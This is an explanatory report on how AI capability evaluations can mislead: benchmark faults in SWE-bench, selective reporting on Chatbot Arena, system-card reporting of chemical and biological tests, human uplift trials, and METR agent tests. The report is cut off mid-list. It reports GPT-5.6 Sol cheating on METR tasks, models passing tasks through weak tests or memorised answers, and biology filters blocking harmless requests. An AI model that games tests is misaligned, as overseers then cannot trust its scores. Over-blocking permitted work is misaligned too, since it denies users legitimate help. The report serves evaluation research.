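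These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4%, so the fairer comparison is between "at least 16%" for Verified and "about 30%" for Pro. Pro still isn't necessarily the worse benchmark, because OpenAI's filter covered all of Pro's tasks and also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, and the agents did in 4.1%.

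The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were all impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models must have passed some of them through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements, or memorized solutions. The score could therefore be too high or too low, and it's impossible to tell which from the total alone.

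### Who found the errors

The university researchers contributed the idea, the method of collecting tasks and the automatic scoring. OpenAI paid for most of the checking. Reviewing each of 1,699 tasks three times took about 5,100 reviews, which few university groups could afford. Outsiders had also noticed problems. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of them, and cites work the Agentless team was doing on the same faults at the time.

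The later audit found at least 82 faulty problems in Verified, even though it had passed a strict screening. The most likely explanation is that in 2024 the developers mostly had to imagine how a valid solution might fail, while in 2026 OpenAI could start from the problems a strong model repeatedly failed. If so, a benchmark needs checking again as models improve, even if its tasks stay the same.

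OpenAI helped to build Verified, audited it, recommended its successor and audited that too. It also competes with the other companies on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. The research group Epoch AI runs 484 of Verified's 500 tasks itself, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* refers readers to its own review of the benchmark. But nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated its audit of either benchmark. OpenAI released all its annotations in 2024, which made them easy to check, but its 2026 posts give only selected examples.

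### What a wrong score does to a safety judgement

Tests that reject correct solutions lead to underestimates of a model's ability, which are the more worrying error when a company wants to rule out a danger. Contamination and weak tests lead to overestimates, which mostly push a company towards caution but can also hide progress if an older model's inflated score makes its successor look like a small improvement.

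Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model scores 65% on Verified. A new model can solve 75% of the 418 problems in which the audit found no fault. If it fails all 82 faulty problems, it scores about 63% and stays below the threshold. If it passes 31 of them because it has memorized what their tests require, it scores about 69% and crosses the threshold with the same programming skill.

OpenAI wrote in July that flawed evaluations could misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. It didn't identify any release decision that the flaws had changed. For o3-mini, a somewhat higher or lower score would have made little difference, since the model was already rated Medium in other categories.

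### Chatbot Arena and private testing

Even with sound tasks, a score can also mislead if a company makes many attempts and publishes only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began as an academic project. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more.

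Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Companies could keep the scores of unreleased variants secret. Every score includes some luck, so the highest of several is too high on average, even if the variants are equally good. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

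Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their estimate of the advantage is hard to rely on because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. A version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, with an abstract that no longer names Meta.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread between variants. It put the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and expected that advantage to vanish as new votes came in. It also wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test several variants, and that the two identical copies had overlapping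 margins of error.

The overlap doesn't answer the main objection, because picking the best of many scores exploits this kind of random variation. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way. With margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena is right that new votes would gradually remove this advantage, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a variant that happens to suit the site's voters. LMArena, however, thinks helping companies find their best model is a good thing. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the operators' first reply, thought the arrangement encouraged companies to game the ranking and hid useful information about their other attempts.

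Arena scores measure what people like, so they are weak evidence of dangerous capabilities. But a company could be just as selective in a safety test, by trying several versions of a model or harness and reporting one result. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish every score and limit private variants, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a developer has tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in. Readers would then know that the developer had tested many variants, but not how the others scored.

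## What three system cards said about chemical and biological tests

Outsiders could find faults in SWE-bench and Chatbot Arena because much of the material was public. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon are harder to inspect because companies keep many of the questions private. Outsiders know these tests mainly from system cards. In August 2025, researchers proposed a standard for what system cards should contain. Two months later, three of the researchers used the standard to compare cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that some omissions made the scores easy to misread.

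### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) limits the first version of its reporting standard to benchmarks, leaving out red teaming and trials with human participants. The team came from METR, Stanford University, the policy research group GovAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. SecureBio also makes some of the tests that companies use, so its staff helped to set the rules for reporting on their own tests.

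The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance (3 criteria).** The company explains which danger the test relates to and which scores would rule that danger in or out. It also gives a sample question and answer.
- **Test construction, grading and scoring (9).** This group covers the number of questions, the form of the answers, the origin of the answer key, and how well human or AI graders agreed.
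- **Elicitation (3).** The company states which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, and what it did to draw out the model's best performance.
- **Performance (3).** The card includes average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline (5).** The company reports how human experts did on the same test, or explains why it has no human comparison and offers another.
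- **Interpretation (5).** The company states its conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how it expects performance to develop, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. The information has to be in the system card itself, because readers should be able to find the evidence in one place. A company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

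STREAM grades how well a company describes a test, so a company could run a poor test, describe it fully and get top marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe. They wanted different reviewers to reach similar grades, and reviewers can agree much more easily on whether a card includes the number of test items than on whether those items resemble the work of building a weapon. In medicine, the CONSORT guidelines similarly set out what a clinical trial report must contain, and readers then judge the trial for themselves.

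### How the three cards did

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose these cards partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or too little for a useful comparison, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

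For most tests, two researchers separately checked the card against every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, using a majority vote in a few cases. For Gemini, only one researcher did the first check because they were short of time. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other reasonable people might grade the same cards differently.

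| System card | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and on weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 (26%) |

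The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain tests; a multiple-choice test, for example, needs no graders. Partial and full compliance also count equally, so 55% doesn't mean that OpenAI supplied 55% of the information.

Google DeepMind's card was the least complete by this measure. All three companies used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind was the only one to give labelled confidence intervals for the results, but it also left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the cards, and found that the companies had met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part, including eight fully. Each company could therefore have improved its card a good deal by adopting what the other two did better.

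Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models but not how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores to the chart, the model beat experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Evaluators often treat a score below the expert level as a reason to rule out a danger, but they could not do so with these results. The virology comparison makes the model look better than it should, however, because the human experts had taken a harder version of the test.

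No card met the remaining seven criteria. The researchers drew particular attention to three of these gaps.

Anthropic used a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" and described their subject only in general terms. Without sample questions, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which are very different abilities for someone trying to build a weapon.

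Full details of elicitation were also missing, so an outsider can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from poor prompts and too little time.

No company stated what combination of results would have led it to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't say how the results would combine. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of good practice, in which a company lists five conditions and raises its risk rating if the model meets three. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks. The company gives the list to government institutes before it runs the tests, so it can't change the conditions afterwards without their knowledge.

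These results are from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards had been getting more detailed. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes several of the details they wanted, such as the number of attempts and the reason for leaving out some tasks, but it gives them for hacking tests, which STREAM doesn't yet cover. Mowshowitz's complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that readers still couldn't tell which biology results would have changed a company's conclusion. One card on hacking and one reader's complaint are too little evidence to establish how well 2026 cards report biological tests in general.

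### How OpenAI changed ProtocolQA

The research organisation FutureHouse created ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test of whether models can correct faults in laboratory procedures. For the o3 system card, OpenAI had models write their own answers instead, to make the test harder and more realistic.

There is a good case for removing the multiple-choice options. Someone whose experiment has failed doesn't get a short list of possible causes. Options also help a model guess an answer it doesn't know, by ruling out implausible choices or picking up clues from the wording. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that multiple-choice scores may be a poor guide to how well a model answers open questions.

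But the new scores aren't comparable with published ones, and no simple correction can fix this, because changing the question format can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has four options per question. Model A knows 50% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, so it scores about 62.5%. Model B knows only 40%, but it can always rule out two wrong options on the rest, so it scores about 70%. If both models have to write their own answers and get no credit for guesses, A scores 50% and B scores 40%.

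Human scores from the multiple-choice version can't be used for the open version either, because the answer options helped the experts too. The company needs new experts to take the open version and a way to grade written answers, which is often another AI model. A grader may be so strict that it rejects a correct answer for using different units, or so lenient that it accepts a vague one. Other researchers have found that AI graders can favour models from their own family. STREAM therefore asks companies to name the grading model and state whether they checked it against human experts or another AI grader.

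According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI explained the ProtocolQA change very clearly but was less clear about the virology test. OpenAI stated in the card that it used a version with one correct option per question, but did not explain how this format might affect the results. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. When SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, which requires picking every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

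The easier format probably hid an improvement, though OpenAI's version also had slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored its advice. Still, the error made a new model look no more capable than the old one, which is more worrying than overstating its capability.

Some test designers have found that multiple-choice questions that ask for every correct option are harder than questions that ask for a written answer, because good writing can hide gaps in a language model's knowledge.

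### Results with and without safeguards

Tests can miss a model's knowledge when the model refuses to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report results for two versions of each model, one that refuses nothing and one with its safeguards in place.

The unrestricted version gives an idea of what attackers could do if they got past the safeguards. They might use a jailbreak, which is a prompt that defeats the safeguards, or retrain the model through a service that the company sells, or steal it. Tests of the protected version measure how well the safeguards work. The two results together lead to four different situations:

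| | Protected version refuses dangerous requests | Protected version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unrestricted version lacks dangerous abilities** | Release is probably safe, even if anyone can download the model | Release may still be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Unrestricted version has dangerous abilities** | Release through the company's own servers may be safe, if the company guards against theft and retraining | The company should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

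Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models that were already public. They had no access to unrestricted versions, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then had an AI model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 showed about equal ability, each getting 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%.

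If a company considers anything above 60% on the chemistry questions too dangerous, o1 may be safe to offer with restrictions, but GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards first. If the limit is 80%, both models may be safe to release. The researchers chose these limits only as illustrations, and 39 requests are too few for a firm judgement on any model. Still, the example shows that a company can need to make different decisions about two models with the same ability, which it would miss if it tested only the unrestricted versions.

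One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If a model can't help with a weapon even when it refuses nothing, its refusal rate shouldn't affect the release. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still helps the company prepare for later models. This largely concedes the objection for the current model. A better reply is that testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do, so evidence that the safeguards work gives some protection against capabilities the testers missed.

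Testing only the unrestricted version can also underestimate what the released model can do. McCaslin and colleagues point out that on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may damage its skills.

### Secrecy and outside attestation

Companies object that a detailed report on a dangerous test could help an attacker. It might reveal which steps towards a weapon a model is good at, or which methods bring out the most harmful answers. Publicity alone might also give someone the idea. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological tests sorts information into three tiers to manage this risk:

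- The public can see the research question, the general method, the main findings and the study's limitations, as well as full methods and results for public benchmarks.
- Trusted experts and government agencies can also see complete threat models, detailed methods and most details of elicitation.
- Only the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk can see specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private test sets.

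Secrecy is a poor explanation for the missing sample questions, because the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing one question from each benchmark with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, removed. OpenAI had already published redacted questions in a 2024 study of biological threats. Stating which scores would have raised a model's risk rating also seems unlikely to help an attacker.

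The objection is stronger for elicitation, because the same methods could help someone misuse the model. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted companies to publish this information, but the group didn't reach a consensus. The brief suggests publishing general facts instead, such as the kinds of tools used or the number of hours testers spent. The methods can also be commercially valuable, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a company that withholds them is protecting the public or its business.

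The brief also allows companies to share less when a model crosses a capability threshold. This makes sense for security, but the public may then get the least detail about the most dangerous models, where the case for release depends most on safeguards.

McCaslin and colleagues propose letting a company leave sensitive details out of the card, show them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement about them. A company that does this gets credit under STREAM, so it doesn't lose marks for protecting dangerous information. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that companies give government institutes their full methods and results, and that the institutes write public summaries.

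An attestation is useful only if readers know what the third party checked and what it concluded. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported giving the American and British government institutes early access, including for biological tests. The card's section on outside assessments summarises the findings of METR, Apollo Research and the security company Pattern Labs, but lists only the subjects of the two institutes' tests. Readers can therefore tell that the institutes had a chance to test the model, but not whether OpenAI's own biological tests were sound.

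Even a good attestation can't fully replace publication. Many people worked on SWE-bench's faults over several years, and a careful first screening missed some. A single institute with a few weeks before a launch is likely to miss faults too.

### Reporting outside system cards

Published benchmark papers often contain the information that system cards omit. The human scores that Reed and colleagues added to Gemini's results came from papers by the tests' makers and other researchers, so Google DeepMind could have added some of them with little effort. But independent reporting also has large gaps. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. They built a website that combines what is known about each result and shows what is missing.

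In the collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. These settings included temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of them on average.

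These settings matter because evaluators often disagree. In 94 of the 181 cases where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. Such comparisons are rarely possible, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

Ghosh and colleagues report that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, but some of the gaps may come from the database itself. Much of the documentation comes from a separate set of benchmark descriptions, which they could match to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A paper might contain details that never reached the database. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the information is hard to find than that evaluators never published it.

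STREAM and Evaluation Cards suit different purposes. A STREAM review takes several people and covers one kind of danger, but it can show whether a company has explained how a score relates to risk. Evaluation Cards cover far more results and give no grades. They record which part of a benchmark and which scoring rule each score comes from. This helps prevent the confusion that two versions of ProtocolQA, for example, could cause.

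In Ghosh and colleagues' collection, 0.8% of the results for safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. That is encouraging for public safety tests but doesn't help with private ones. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions without access to them, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's system card or on someone who has seen the test.

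## Biology trials by companies and a published randomised trial

Companies' biology tests measure what a model knows, and publishing every question would not show what a person could do with its help. Uplift studies come closer, but their results depend heavily on the participants' task. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, people who had Claude wrote much better plans for acquiring a bioweapon than people without it. In a laboratory trial that summer, novices rarely completed a series of physical tasks, with or without AI.

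### Anthropic's trial of written plans

Anthropic reported its trial in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute compared seven AI companies and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

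Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the most accessible alternative. People using the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical errors in their plans, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering.

A trial with groups this small can reliably detect only a large difference. If marks within each group typically varied by 20 percentage points from the average, the difference between two groups of nine would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the trial can't show how much a better mark would have improved anyone's chance of success. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's caveat that both models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

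Anthropic then had to decide whether to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards. Its framework required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic called the step precautionary and wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

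The trial was one of several tests behind that decision, along with red teaming and sets of virology questions. Participants who used Sonnet 4 had also written better plans than the control group, so an improvement over using the internet can't have been enough by itself to trigger the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic continued to count critical errors in later trials. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. It seems unlikely that Opus 4.6 was really worse at virology than the older Opus 4.5, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

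### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical work instead. Most of the team worked at Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author, also helped write the STREAM reporting standard.

The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google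 DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

The researchers preregistered completion of the three central tasks as their main outcome. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each one came from. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

Some of the other results favoured AI. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference slightly too small to be statistically significant. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Those 21 results are far from independent, because the same people appear in every step and nobody could complete a later step without the earlier ones.

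The models often gave wrong answers in the DNA assembly task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Participants may also have used the models poorly, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to one. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone probably wouldn't have helped much.

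These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Opus 4 was available in both trials, and the same model could greatly improve a written plan but give little help to someone who has to keep cells alive. The tasks also differed, as Anthropic asked for a plan to acquire a weapon, while Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials. Even together, the two results don't show whether a novice could do the whole job, because nobody in either trial had to carry out their own plan in a laboratory.

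### Why nine completions can't rule out uplift

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would complete the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to do so. Only nine people across both groups completed them, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead.

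With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculate that, at the internet group's success rate, it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or had no effect would still put the chance of a doubling at about 40% after learning only that the difference wasn't significant.

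Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than an outcome registered in advance.

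The interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of success, and it includes the effect the trial was designed to detect, an increase of about 2.15 times. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make novices many times more successful at this kind of task. It can't show that the models gave no help, or so little that a company could ignore it.

### The models were old when the paper appeared

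When the trial began on 26 June 2025, participants had the newest models from the three companies, including Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 less than four months later.

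The paper appeared online as a preprint, so peer review didn't cause this delay. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the team then had to analyse the results. A company with a few weeks before a launch can't run a trial like this on the model it is about to release. It would have to test an earlier version and accept that the two models differ.

Newer models probably help more, so the estimate of 1.42 is likely too low for them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, since specialised biology models have improved and people are learning to use AI better. Their finding about the gap between test scores and laboratory work may hold for longer. They chose the models they tested partly for strong results on biology benchmarks, including the virology and protocol tests that companies report in system cards, but those results were a poor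 guide to whether a novice would finish the laboratory work.

### Outside criticism of the company tests

In a June 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg questioned whether companies' biology tests measure the risk of someone developing a bioweapon. Hong and colleagues cite the article for the point that benchmarks miss hands-on skill that is hard to write down.

Anthropic had accepted some of this. In the passage on AI for Less Suffering, the company wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger study of people doing real laboratory tasks, through the Frontier Model Forum and with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This was very probably the trial by Hong and colleagues, since both organisations funded it. Each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design. The AI companies' industry body therefore helped pay for a trial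 whose main result made their models look less dangerous. However, the trial was registered in advance and assessed blind, so it is hard to see how the funding could have affected the result.

Other critics object to the thresholds. Anthropic's framework now has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

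Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that CB-2 previously covered any significant help to people who wanted to develop new weapons, so the new threshold is strictly harder to reach. He complains that Anthropic's system card calls the change a clarification, although the framework calls it a revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an "updated threshold" for new weapons in its contents. The change matters because, on a plain reading, Anthropic's next major model would have met the old threshold. Anthropic wrote that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

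### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers two forms of the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 lacks some of them and is available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default because it hadn't ruled out CB-1 for earlier models, Mythos 5 was generally stronger, and the company saw no compelling evidence to the contrary. Automated tests gave some support for this decision. For example, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But none of the human exercises in the card tested people with only a basic technical background, the group CB-1 concerns. Most participants were scientists with doctorates or specialists in using language models.

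CB-2 was much harder to judge, and Anthropic placed the model near the border. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models, and every pair had access to Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The pairs had 16 hours, and graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

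Anthropic infers that the model may have cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but six pairs are very few. If expertise had made no difference, general biologists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is more useful as a sign that the specialists had no large advantage. No group worked without AI, so it's hard to tell whether the model removed that advantage or the task never gave them much of one. The estimate of working days is the graders' opinion, not a measurement.

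The other human trials were also small. In one, five teams of three developed scenarios for a biological attack and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and because it had poor judgement, often carrying on with a plan after noticing a flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. It adds that AI often does worse in real settings than on tidy tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering.

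Hong and colleagues had found that effect in biology four months earlier, but Anthropic doesn't cite their trial or any other published uplift trial as a reason for either judgement. The omission probably made little difference, because results from novices are weak evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, and a trial of weaker models couldn't have ruled out CB-1 for Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic could have used the trial to show how far success on written tasks can overstate success in a laboratory, instead of relying on an analogy with software.

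### How Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5

Three months later, Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), the two models differed only modestly across the biology tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore treated Opus 5.5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. The summary mentions no published trial.

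Comparing Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 saves time and makes sense if the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 was sound. But any mistake in that judgement carries over to Opus 5.5, and a series of modest improvements could take a model across a threshold without any one looking important. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends that Anthropic develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

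Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design, the organisation behind the crop exercise for Mythos 5, as outside testers of the model. But METR (2026) tested how far the model could speed up AI research, so its work doesn't bear on the biology thresholds.

Comparisons between models can also reveal inconsistent safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. It judged Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 but gave it weaker biology filters than Fable 5. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asked why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus 5 didn't. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, which removed the inconsistency for the newer model.

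### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Adding safeguards because a test "cannot rule out" danger is easiest to justify when the test is weak. Suppose a company wants stronger safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, and its only evidence is a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. That trial found no significant difference, so the company would add nothing if it waited for proof of danger. It would add safeguards if its policy were to do so unless the trial ruled out a doubling, because the interval goes up to 2.62. The second policy also removes the incentive to avoid safeguards by running a trial too small to find anything.

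For two months, this caution kept many biologists with harmless questions from getting answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 card that it had designed Fable 5's filters for robustness and wide coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would make them more precise later. In August it cut the number of biology requests the filters blocked by about 85%, because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters still blocked areas such as virology and toxicology, where legitimate research can also help an attacker.

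But a company that says it "cannot rule out" a danger isn't estimating how large the danger is, and one that had run no tests could truthfully say the same. The uncertainty is a reason to add safeguards, but the model is then safe to release only if they work against people determined to get past them. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Mythos 5 was low partly because of its filters and access limits, and partly because it judged that hostile states weren't making it a priority to steal the model. It conceded that such a state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards. More uplift trials wouldn't show whether the safeguards work or whether a state will try to steal the model.

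Anthropic also applied the principle unevenly. It put Mythos 5 in CB-1 because it had no compelling evidence against doing so, but it ruled out CB-2 on a best guess that the model fell short. If it had required equally compelling evidence to rule out CB-2, it would probably have put the model there too, since it described the model as near the border. It still restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills despite the lower rating.

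A precautionary rating can also reduce a company's incentive to investigate further. Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5 card that once it has safeguards in place for a threshold, it may examine less closely whether a model has crossed that threshold, because the answer matters less to its overall assessment. This is a sensible use of limited time before a launch, but if companies stop running novice trials once safeguards are in place, they won't know how much the uplift has grown since 2025 or how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed.

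## Agent tests of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In an agent test the model does the work itself, so evaluators need no human participants and can finish in weeks. But the score depends heavily on conditions the evaluators choose, such as the harness, the number of attempts and the token budget (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do from one set of runs, because the model had often cheated and there was more than one reasonable way to score the cheating.

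### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. "Length" here means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
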